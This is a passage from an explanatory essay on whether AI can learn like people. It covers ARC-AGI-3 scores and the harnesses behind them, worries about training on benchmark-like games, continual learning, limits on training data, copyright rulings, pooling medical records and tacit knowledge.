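These results suggest that models don't need trillions of words to learn most English grammar. A large model uses the rest of its training text to learn medicine, law, programming and dozens of languages, none of which a 13-year-old has mastered. The 75,000-fold gap therefore exaggerates the model's inefficiency. But a child learns by watching, touching and asking questions too, so counting words understates the child's experience.

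The gap also concerns learning from scratch. A trainee and a pretrained model would both arrive at the clinic with earlier training, and the owner would care more about how quickly each learns something new.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

Chollet and his colleagues designed a test of this. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small video games, which a player sees as a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. The games draw only on knowledge that almost everyone has, for example that objects persist and things fall. They contain no words, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". Players learn the basics in early levels and combine them in later ones. The foundation publishes 25 of the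 games and keeps the other 110 private.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them completed. This is what the foundation means when it says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person would not complete them all.

If a typical successful person needs *h* actions to complete a level and the model needs *a*, the model scores (*h* / *a*)² for that level, with a small bonus for needing fewer actions than the person. A model that takes 20 actions where a person takes 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Thinking between actions doesn't affect the score, so the test measures how much experience of a game the model needs, not how much computing power it uses.

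Scores rose quickly during 2026:

| Model | Games | Test software | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (at release, March) | Private | Standard | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | Private | Standard | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Private | Standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Private | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | Public | OpenAI's settings | 38.3% |
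| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Private | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Private | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Private | OpenAI's settings | 99.9% |

The first figure depends on a change in the scoring rules. At launch, the foundation compared models with the second-best of its ten human players, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The foundation later switched to roughly the middle player among those who finished a level, which is easier to match. The change makes little difference to the trend. As late as July, Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called a score of 7.8% scandalously bad, because it was tiny by human standards, and scandalously good, because it was nearly 20 times GPT-5.5's score.

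### Two scores for one model

GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from the same weights but different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes each frame of the game to the model and returns the model's move. Under the foundation's standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The other harness uses features that OpenAI offers its customers. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the record when it grows too long (compaction).

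OpenAI had already explained why this matters in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The standard harness discarded all of GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on those games.

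Astra's 37-point gap therefore reflects its memory more than its ability to work out a game's rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 96.7% under OpenAI's settings even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best score under the standard harness. When it ran at maximum effort and could remember its own thinking, it used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way.

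Critics objected to the higher score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored under the standard harness. The fair comparison between the two models is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%. But the higher score is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, who also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that are available to every customer but rejects software custom-made for the benchmark. Custom software can produce impressive but misleading results. With one handcrafted harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored 0% with or without the harness.

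ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra's 99.9% score makes it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. Most of the games take a person only a few minutes. The run cost about $340 for each of the 55 private games in that set, while the foundation paid people roughly $13 per attempt, so Astra was much more expensive than a person even though it learned efficiently from experience.

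### Practising for the test

A high score on a game shows quick learning only if the game is unfamiliar to the model. The ARC Prize Foundation believes developers had trained their models, deliberately or not, on tasks like those in its first two tests. In one run, Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to the colours used in the foundation's puzzles without being told which number stood for which colour.

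*Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), from the technology company Cognizant, describes a model with only 75 million parameters that was trained from scratch on puzzles of this type. The model solved about 76% of the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1. It took a little over four hours on one chip. The model has no language and can do nothing else, so the score alone is not evidence of general intelligence. The same approach solved only about 17% of the harder puzzles in ARC-AGI-2.

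ARC-AGI-3 is harder to practise for because its private games use mostly different mechanics from the public ones, but developers could still build thousands of similar games and train on those. Claude Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the test was published, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this is consistent with training on that genre of game, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. OpenAI had access to the format for months before releasing Astra, so the same doubt applies to Astra's result.

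If developers did train on similar games, the scores would still show some transfer, from practice games to private ones with different mechanics. But practice games are closer to the private ones than text is to an unfamiliar game. This transfer is also consistent with premise 3, because somebody first had to build practice material for the ability.

### The case that models learn too slowly

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people do. He compared a student of competitive programming who practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best with another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever expected the second student to have the better career. He thought models were even more extreme versions of the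 first, because developers train them on every contest problem they can find. The analogy fits Cheng and colleagues' results, in which large gains in mathematics came with small gains or losses elsewhere.

Bouchard (2025), in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, discusses AlphaStar, a system that DeepMind built to play the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 human games, then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the level of the best players. A person who played eight hours a day for 20 years would have less than seven years of play, so AlphaStar needed about 9,000 times as much. Bouchard also distinguishes doing many things from generalising. MuZero, another DeepMind system, learned 57 Atari games but couldn't play a 58th without more training.

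Sceptics sometimes call the abilities of such systems frozen skills. When people say that someone can play StarCraft, they assume she will adapt if an opponent tries something new. A system with fixed weights can't adapt in that way, so opponents who play it repeatedly can find its weaknesses and keep exploiting them. Most work also changes over time. An insurer rewrites its rules, a new virus arrives or a clinic replaces its software, and a skill that was adequate last year no longer is. On this argument, adding frozen skills doesn't produce general intelligence, however many a developer adds.

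The argument is strong against AlphaStar and weaker against recent language models, which can adapt within a task. GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended, though that data may have covered the first game in the series. Astra learned the rules of dozens of games without instructions. Bouchard claimed that language models had made "no progress" on generalisation or data efficiency, but a reader objected at the time that OpenAI's o3 had already matched people on the first ARC test. Bouchard's claim is much harder to defend after September 2026. But none of these results shows a model keeping what it learned after the game ends.

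Roitblat argues that the learning should not be credited to the model. He calls models' dependence on people "anthropogenic debt", and includes in it even the choice of problems, the measures of progress and the prompt. In his view, people do the difficult part by turning an open problem into a well-defined one, and the machine only adjusts its parameters.

Roitblat illustrates what is missing with a puzzle about a chessboard that has had two opposite corners of the same colour cut off. The task is to determine whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. A computer could try every arrangement, but a person may notice that this is impossible because each domino must cover one square of each colour, and the board now has 32 of one colour and 30 of the other. Roitblat says that current models can repeat such an insight if someone has published it but can't produce one for a problem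 without a known answer. OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open problem in mathematics, counts against this claim.

Some items on his list also don't show that a model lacks general intelligence. Children don't choose how many neurons they have or invent their own schooling, and nobody takes this as evidence that they lack it. Reliance on people matters more when a model needs their help again for every new skill. A developer who has to gather data, write a scoring rule and retrain the model each time a clinic changes its procedures is still doing part of the learning. ARC-AGI-3 removes some of that help, since the model has to discover the goal, but the foundation still chose the games and made sure that each had a solution.

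Roitblat's point about evidence is more secure. He argues that a system's success on a problem doesn't show how the system solved it, because a general method and a method that works only on one test can both pass that test. Cognizant's small model is an example of the test-specific method.

### Long contexts, stored notes and changing weights

Optimists reply to the frozen-skills argument that a model can handle a task that wasn't in its training by using its context, the text available to it as it works, without any change to its weights. If the context is long enough, or the model keeps good notes, it may not need to learn in any other way. Astra's 99.9% is the best evidence for this reply. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* even describes carrying lessons from one level to the next as continual learning.

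Continual learning usually refers to the more demanding task of learning lastingly from experience after deployment without losing earlier skills. A rough calculation shows the difference in scale. If the doctor and her patients talk for four hours a day at 150 words a minute, the transcripts come to about 48,000 tokens a day. They would fill the 175,000-token context in OpenAI's experiment before the end of the fourth day. Over 220 working days, the model would have to compress more than 10 million tokens into that space, a ratio of about 60 to 1.

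Notes can hold rules that the model has put into words, such as which insurer rejects which form. They are less suited to skills that come from many small corrections. A trainee who has examined 1,000 rashes sees things that she couldn't learn by reading her own notes on them. It isn't clear how much this limits a model, and we can't find out from games that last twenty minutes. A large model may already have learned about rashes in pretraining and need only a few notes about a particular clinic.

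The alternative is to keep adjusting the weights. The main obstacle is that a network can lose what it learned earlier as it learns something new. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add one to other digits and then to add two. As it learned the second set of sums, it quickly lost the first, an effect they called catastrophic interference. Cheng and colleagues' Gemma model got worse on all 14 other tests after training on worked solutions in mathematics, which shows that models with billions of weights can still have a similar problem.

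Researchers can partly protect a model's old skills in several ways. One is to mix old examples in with the new ones, which works but requires the developer to keep the old data and train on them again. In 2017, James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind published a method that estimates how much each weight matters for earlier tasks and penalises changes to the important ones. This leaves the model less freedom to learn new skills. RL also changes a model less than imitation does. Huan and colleagues found that RL shifted Qwen's internal representations of mathematics problems less than half as far as training on worked examples did.

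Besides forgetting old tasks, networks can lose the ability to learn new ones. Shibhansh Dohare, Rich Sutton and colleagues reported in 2024 that this happened gradually to networks trained on a long series of tasks, until they did no better than a much simpler network. Regularly resetting a few little-used units prevented this in their experiments.

A 2025 system called SEAL, by Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues, came closer to what a clinic would need. It reads a passage, writes its own study notes and trains on them, which stores the information in its weights. Its accuracy on questions about passages it could no longer access rose from about 33% to 47%. But as it trained on more passages, it did worse on the earlier ones.

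Solving these problems would let a model get much of its missing data on the job, though the clinic would still have to give it access to the work. If every clinic's copy fed what it learned back into one shared model, the developer would also have to prevent patient details stored in the weights from appearing in other clinics' answers.

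## Public text and private records as training data

Until models can retain what they learn on the job, developers have to collect most of their data beforehand, and premise 4 is that they can't do this for many abilities. Some of the missing data exist, but others own them, have to protect them, or keep them in a form that outsiders can't easily use. Public text is the easiest data to get, so its supply affects how soon developers will depend on other kinds.

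### How much public text there is

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated how much usable text people have put on the public web and when developers would be training on all of it. They started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. With an average of around 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and about four bytes per token, that makes roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, their median estimate was 510 trillion, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

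They adjusted this total for quality and repetition. Much of the web is junk, and earlier experiments suggested that developers can use only 10% to 40% of it without harming the model. But a model can also train on the same text more than once, which they treated as multiplying the supply by up to five. They estimated the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, which is a fifth of 510 trillion, counted three times. Their 90% range is 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

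The largest training sets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 300 trillion in just under four years. A projection that also accounted for how fast computing power could grow gave a median date of 2028 and an 80% range of 2026 to 2032. The median date becomes 2027 if developers use five times the usually recommended number of tokens per parameter.

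The same group had predicted in 2022 that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They revised the date because other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than books and papers, and that repeating text during training did little harm. The supply of usable text therefore depends on training methods as well as on how much people write.

In May 2026, the group's web page still gave the 2024 figures. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 also cites a range of 2026 to 2032, according to Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*. The training sets that developers disclose have grown more slowly than projected. Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in 2024. *CypherTurn* (2026) gives 28.5 trillion for the Chinese model GLM-5, released in February 2026, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports more than 32 trillion for its model. The 2024 trend would have put the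 largest set at about 58 trillion by now. If growth of 2.4-fold a year resumed from 32 trillion, training sets would reach 300 trillion in late 2028. If they only doubled every two years, as they have since Llama 3, they would reach it around the end of 2032. OpenAI gives only a minimum for GPT-6 Astra, so the largest sets may be bigger than these.

A worldwide total can also hide severe shortages. *Arkios* (2026) describes a small English and Nepali model whose developers could find only about 4.18 billion distinct tokens of public Nepali text, or one seventy-thousandth of 300 trillion. They expected that enlarging the model without more Nepali text would mostly improve its English. Premise 4 is about such shortages, and it could be true even if the total supply lasted for decades.

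### Repeated and synthetic text

The simplest remedy for a shortage is to train on the same text again. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites experiments from 2023 in which up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text, but the benefit of further passes shrank quickly. With too many passes, a model starts to memorise the text instead of learning from it. Developers can discourage this with weight decay, which pulls the model's weights towards zero during training. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, a model with 257 million parameters trained repeatedly on 100 million tokens had an average loss (prediction error) of 3.88 with ordinary weight decay and 3.42 with a much stronger setting. Also hiding random words in the text helped about as much as having 1.3 times the data. However, all the models were small, and the larger ones suffered more from the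 shortage of distinct text.

Another remedy is synthetic data, which is produced by models. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) added model-generated reasoning to 10 billion tokens of documents. A new model trained on the expanded documents kept improving, particularly at mathematics, while one trained on four passes through the originals levelled off.

Synthetic data can also make models worse. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on text generated by the one before. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers called this degradation "model collapse".

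When models train on text written by earlier models, rare material disappears first. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, and each new model trains on 1,000 documents written by the previous one. Even if every model reproduces the frequencies it saw, there is a 37% chance that none of the first 1,000 generated documents mentions the disease, in which case no later model can learn about it. The chance that the disease disappears within ten generations is about 84%. A topic found in half the documents would almost certainly survive all ten.

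In practice, developers don't have to throw the original text away. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 how much difference this makes, using a simple statistical model that they could solve exactly. If each generation's data replace the previous generation's, the error after *n* generations is *n* times the first error. If the data accumulate instead, it is at most

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

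times the first error, which never exceeds 1.65 however large *n* becomes. After ten generations, the error has grown tenfold in one case and by at most 55% in the other. They found the same contrast in experiments with language models, so collapse is a risk that developers can manage.

But preventing collapse doesn't add facts missing from the data. Synthetic data have worked best where a program can check them. Villalobos and colleagues give the examples of AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry, which learned from generated geometry problems. A developer could generate a million insurance claims and check them against the insurer's published rules. But if the insurer has an unwritten habit of refusing claims for a certain blood test for patients under forty, the generated claims won't reflect it.

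### Websites that turn crawlers away

Developers also face growing restrictions on public text. Website owners use a file called robots.txt to specify which crawlers may collect their pages. The file has no legal force by itself, but many developers say they respect it. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited 14,000 web domains that supplied three widely used collections of training text. Between mid-2023 and April 2024, the share of text from sites that completely barred at least one AI organisation's crawler rose from about 1% to between 5% and 7%. Among the largest and best-maintained sites, it rose within a year from under 3% to between 20% and 33%. News sites added restrictions fastest, and by April 2024 nearly 45% of the text on large news sites was barred to at least one crawler.

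The loss to any one developer was smaller. Owners of the largest sites in one collection, C4, barred OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9% of the text on those sites, Google's AI crawler from 9.8% and Meta's from 4.1%. Old copies also survive, since C4 comes from an April 2019 crawl. An owner who blocked crawlers in 2023 mainly kept newer pages out of later collections.

The blocked pages are also not always the ones that models need most. News made up nearly 40% of the text on the largest C4 sites, but Longpre and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of a sample of ChatGPT conversations concerned news. More than 30% asked for creative writing, which the sites had little of. This comparison is only a rough guide to what a model loses, because training on news may help it with other requests.

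Blocking continued after the audit. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that a growing share of sites barred newer crawlers, such as Anthropic's, after their launch. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that reputable news sites were much more likely to restrict AI crawlers than sites that spread misinformation. Ten of the 14 most popular misinformation sites had no such restrictions, so a developer who obeys these restrictions loses reliable journalism first.

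Websites' instructions to crawlers are often inconsistent. Terms of service restricted the use of about 45% of the text in C4, while robots.txt restricted only about 5%. *terms.txt* (2026) points out that OpenAI's training crawler is both the AI crawler that sites most often block by name and the one they most often allow by name. Sites can use robots.txt to refuse a crawler but not to set a price, and *terms.txt* proposes a system of consent and payment for automated visitors.

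Some publishers have privately negotiated a price for their text. *Web Crawler Restrictions* found that the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* had licensing agreements and allowed OpenAI's crawlers while blocking others. Such licences give the buyer text it would otherwise lack, but if each developer licenses different newspapers, no developer gets all of them.

### Copyright and the price of a licence

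In the United States, developers need a licence only if their copying isn't fair use. Courts decide that largely by whether the copying serves a new purpose and whether it harms the market for the original. Two California judges ruled for developers in June 2025, as The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) recounts. William Alsup held that Anthropic could train on books, but he didn't excuse the copies it had downloaded from pirate websites. Anthropic settled the claims over those copies for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per work, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against 13 authors but wrote that such copying would often be illegal, so companies would generally need to pay.

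The first appeals court to consider the question ruled against a developer, ROSS Intelligence, which wanted to build a legal search tool to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Thomson Reuters refused to license its material, according to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026), so ROSS got training examples from a third party that had based them on Westlaw's headnotes, which are editors' summaries of points of law. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit held that this wasn't fair use, partly because it harmed a developing market for headnotes as training data. Both California judges had refused to count lost licence fees as market harm, and Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) finds the decisions hard to reconcile. ROSS's tool couldn't write new text, so the law on chatbots is still unsettled. OpenAI's case was pending in early November.

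ROSS could have done without the headnotes, which matters for premise 4. The judges' opinions were free to use, and ROSS copied the summaries because that was easier. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* quotes the court: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." The ruling may make it more expensive to teach AI legal skill, but developers can still use the law itself. An insurer's claims records, by contrast, have no free equivalent. Thomson Reuters was also using its headnotes to train its own AI products, and a company in that position may refuse to sell to a competitor at any price.

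Where owners will sell, the cost depends on how much text a developer needs. A book of 100,000 words is about 125,000 tokens, so the settlement's $3,000 a book is 2.4 cents a token. At that rate, DeepSeek-V4's 32 trillion tokens would have cost about $770 billion. That is far above a realistic price, because the settlement was compensation for piracy and nobody would pay as much per word for an ordinary web page. Still, it suggests that developers can afford licences for selected material much more easily than for everything they now collect.

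### Patient records in fifty hospitals

Most private text isn't for sale. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging services each hold around a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens. Adding both to the public web would delay the exhaustion of training data by only about a year and a half. They doubt that developers could use much of this text, because it raises privacy problems, is low in quality and is split among many competing companies. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* disputes that data is running out, because developers have trained almost all of their models on the public web. Private records might be much more useful than private chat, since they show professionals at work.

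Suppose a developer wants a model to recognise a rare disease earlier than doctors usually do. The disease affects one patient in 100,000, and each hospital has the records of 200,000 patients, so each has about two cases. If the model needs 100 examples, the developer needs records from about 50 hospitals.

Privacy law is the first obstacle. In the United States, a hospital can share records without the patients' permission once it has removed 18 kinds of identifier, including names, small geographical areas and dates more exact than a year. Without dates, the records don't show whether a rash came before a fever, so the hospital has to replace them with intervals or ask a statistical expert to certify that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. That risk is harder to rule out with a rare disease, because the diagnosis may identify the patient. Removing names also makes it hard to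 match records from the same person. Someone with an unexplained illness may visit three hospitals before getting a diagnosis, and in the pooled data she could appear as three people, two of them without the disease.

Then someone has to make the records compatible. Two hospitals may write the same normal blood sugar as 99 and 5.5 because they use different units. One hospital confirms the disease with a genetic test, while another diagnoses it from symptoms. Shared standards for codes and units help with the first problem, but staff still have to match each hospital's recording practices to them, and much of the useful detail is in doctors' free-text notes.

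Even records in the same format can mislead a model. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from another. A network could identify which system an X-ray came from more than 99% of the time, apparently from differences in how each system takes them. Ranking patients only by hospital system would have placed a patient with pneumonia above one without it about 86% of the time, but it could not tell them apart within a single hospital.

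Hospitals can still pool their records, especially when they already use the same supplier. Epic, a large American vendor of medical records software, runs a database called Cosmos to which its customers can contribute records with identifiers removed. Shane Waxler and colleagues reported in 2025 that it covered 300 million patients from 310 health systems. They trained models on the medical events of 118 million of those patients, and the models generally matched or beat specialised ones on 78 tasks, such as predicting diagnoses. As with ordinary text, larger models trained on more records made better predictions. The training data contained 151 billion tokens, less than half a per cent of the amount used to train DeepSeek-V4.

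Cosmos shows that records can be pooled despite privacy law and incompatible formats. A developer outside it still needs permission, but from one gatekeeper instead of 310. Governments can also require sharing. A European Union regulation that came into force in 2025 is due to open health records to approved research, including training AI, from 2029. Researchers will have to work inside secure systems and won't be able to take the records away.

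No similar rule covers an insurer's claims records or a manufacturer's designs, which their owners may protect as trade secrets. That protection lasts only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep the information secret. Giving it to a developer risks exposing it, because models sometimes repeat their training data word for word. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted more than 10,000 passages of training data from ChatGPT with about $200 of queries. An owner can reduce the risk by training a model only for its own use, but then nobody else benefits from what the model learns.

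### Training without moving the records

Federated learning lets organisations such as hospitals train a shared model without sharing their records. A central server sends each hospital a copy of the model. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients' records and returns only the changes to the weights. In the standard version, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google published in 2017, the server averages these changes in proportion to each hospital's number of records and repeats the process.

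In 2021, Ittai Dayan and colleagues used federated learning at 20 institutions to predict how much oxygen patients with COVID-19 would need. The shared model's average accuracy score across the sites was 16% higher than that of models each trained at a single site. Federated learning avoids moving records between sites, but the records must still be compatible, so every site had to supply the same measurements.

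Averaging can also mask the effect of unusual records. Suppose training on one hospital's 9,500 records would raise a certain weight by 0.02, and training on another hospital's 500 records would lower it by 0.10. The average change across all records is 0.95 × 0.02 − 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.014, so the weight rises. If the smaller hospital is the one that treats the rare disease, the shared model may learn little about it.

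The records don't stay completely private, either. Ligeng Zhu and colleagues showed in 2019 that an attacker who sees the changes to a model can sometimes reconstruct the images it was trained on. Hospitals can add random noise to the changes to prevent this, but the noise makes the model less accurate. Eugene Bagdasaryan and Vitaly Shmatikov found that accuracy fell most for groups with few examples, and patients with a rare disease are such a group.

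### Reading private files at the time of use

For many tasks, a developer doesn't need to train a model on private records, because the finished model can read them when it does the work. Similarly, someone who knows how to check for drug interactions doesn't need to see a patient's prescriptions until the patient arrives. The table gives some clinical examples.

| Task | Where a model could learn the skill | Private data needed to apply it |
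|---|---|---|
| Checking a new drug against a patient's other drugs | Published pharmacology | Her list of prescriptions |
| Appealing against a refused claim | Published rules and sample letters | The claim and the insurer's reply |
| Predicting which claims the insurer will refuse | The insurer's past decisions | The new claim |
| Recognising a rare disease early | Records of many patients at many hospitals | The new patient's record |

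The first two tasks need private data only when the model applies the skill, so fragmented records are no reason to expect a model to lack the skill. Much office work consists of applying common skills to private files, so premise 4 is less damaging than it first appears. Permission to process private data is also easier to obtain than permission to train on it. American hospitals already let outside companies process records on their behalf, under contracts that limit what else the companies may do with the records. Website owners draw a similar distinction between training and use. In *Web Crawler Restrictions*, only 6.5% of sites barred the OpenAI crawler that fetches a page when a user asks for it.

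A model with access to patient records can still misread them. In 2023, Scott Fleming and colleagues had clinicians write instructions for a model to carry out on a patient's record, such as summarising the patient's treatment so far. GPT-4 got 35% of them wrong. It could take in only about 32,000 tokens at once, and current models can take in far more, so the error rate is probably lower now. Longer contexts help less with the last two tasks, where the model has to find a pattern across many records. If each patient's record takes up 20,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V4's context of a million tokens has room for 50 patients.

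A model that can write and run programs can analyze more data than fits in its context. It could search every claim in the clinic's files, count the refusals for each billing code and fit a statistical model to the results. It could then learn much of what it needs about the insurer without the insurer's cooperation. It could also search all 200,000 of the hospital's records for early signs of the rare disease, but it would find only two patients who had it, because the records of the other 98 are held by 49 other hospitals.

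## Skills that are unrecorded or have no agreed standard

The 50 hospitals could pool their records because the records exist. For some of the doctor's other abilities, the data are missing. She may notice that a regular patient looks unwell without being able to say how she knows, which is tacit knowledge. She has local knowledge, such as that the cardiologist across town will fit in an urgent patient this week if someone rings before nine. She has the bodily skill to feel an enlarged spleen with her fingertips. She can also calm a frightened father, but there is no agreed standard for doing this well, and another good doctor might think she did it badly. Each kind of data is missing for a different reason, and developers make up for the gaps in different ways.

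### Tacit knowledge

Michael Polanyi's *Tacit Knowing* (1962) is a classic account of tacit knowledge, which people use but can't put into words. A cyclist keeps her balance without knowing how, and may even have a wrong theory about it. Polanyi thought medical diagnosis was similar. Textbooks list the symptoms of a disease, but a student has to learn at the bedside, under a teacher, what the disease looks like in a patient. In his view, people rely on many small clues while attending to the whole, and often can't say what the clues were.

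His examples also suggest how a machine might learn such things. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice but recognised the man in a film of him walking about. The film contained information that the photographs lacked, and Fuchs didn't have to describe it. A network that learns from examples doesn't need a description either, only a record of what the expert saw and what she concluded. Developers lack such records, but if the clinic filmed 25 patients a day, and the doctor pressed a button whenever one looked unwell, they would have 5,500 labelled films after a year of 220 working days.

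When a job is done entirely on a computer, recordings of the work already exist. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that had introduced an AI assistant. The assistant's developer had trained it on past conversations, labelled by outcome and by whether the agent was a top performer. In the 2025 version of the study, agents with the assistant solved 15% more problems an hour on average. Less experienced agents gained the most, while the best agents gained little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly. The researchers concluded that the assistant had passed on the best agents' habits, which nobody had needed to write down.

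Medicine is starting to produce similar recordings, because many doctors now use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. At the Permanente Medical Group in California, doctors used it in about 2.5 million visits between late 2023 and the end of 2024. A conversation with a frightened father may now leave at least a temporary recording. But consent to note-taking doesn't cover AI training, and the audio doesn't show the doctor's face or what happened after the family went home.

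### Local knowledge

Another kind of unrecorded knowledge concerns what the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) called "the particular circumstances of time and place". In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, he argued that a central planner could never have all the knowledge an economy runs on, because much of it is of this kind. One of his examples was a shipper who earns his living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise travel half empty. Hayek thought statistics could not convey this knowledge to a planner, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter to the decision.

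For an AI developer, the main difficulty is that this knowledge expires. The cardiologist's arrangement for urgent patients may last a month, so a model that learned it in training would soon be wrong. A deployed model could instead ask the receptionist or read a shared calendar. Hayek observed that when tin becomes scarce, its users need to know only that the price has risen, not why. Likewise, an assistant booking an appointment needs to know only the next free time, not why the others are taken.

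Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case by making local knowledge transferable. They describe three ways this happens: software digitises old documents, models extract unspoken know-how from recordings of people at work, and models find patterns that no person could have found, as in fraud detection. Walmart's headquarters, for example, can now learn from sales data what a shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive, such as which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream.

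They then work out who should own a business's assets when knowledge can move. In their model, a headquarters and two café managers each choose how much effort to invest, and bargaining determines what each gets. Let *λ* be the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and let *α* be the fraction of that effort's value she could realise without headquarters. If her knowledge can't leave her, she should own the café, because headquarters gains nothing from owning ovens it doesn't know how to use. If her knowledge can move, central ownership is better whenever

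*λ* > 1 + 3*α*.

A manager who could realise half the value alone (*α* = 0.5) should therefore give up ownership if coordination multiplies the value of her effort by more than 2.5. Below that threshold, central ownership gives her less reason to learn her neighbourhood's tastes, so she might never acquire the knowledge that headquarters wants.

The model also allows for a headquarters that can process information about only some of its cafés. With 50 managers and an *α* of 0.1, the threshold is about 5.5 if headquarters can handle ten cafés and about 1.1 if it can handle all 50. AI would lower the threshold by letting headquarters handle more cafés.

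But the model assumes that AI makes knowledge transferable, so it isn't evidence that AI does. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that people still have an advantage in dexterity, reading faces, handling rare cases and judging unusual tastes. They expect these advantages to shrink, partly because their analysis assumes AI that can do all human cognitive work, which is the point in dispute. Their early evidence comes mainly from retail. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to direct when each shop mixed dough and handed out free samples. The shops were alike and recorded their sales, which made the knowledge unusually easy to collect.

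In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies that headquarters also has tacit knowledge, for example about marketing and supply chains, and that AI could pass it to a local owner, who would then no longer need headquarters. The two sides disagree about who would gain power, but both expect AI to extract much of what people now know only from experience.

### Bodily skill and robot data

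Polanyi also discussed percussion, in which a doctor taps a patient's chest and judges what lies beneath from the sound and the feel. Video shows where the doctor's fingers go but not how hard they press or what they feel. The web has trillions of words but almost no recordings of touch. This gap doesn't matter for a definition of AGI that covers only cognitive tasks, such as Hendrycks and colleagues', but it matters a great deal for one that includes all human work.

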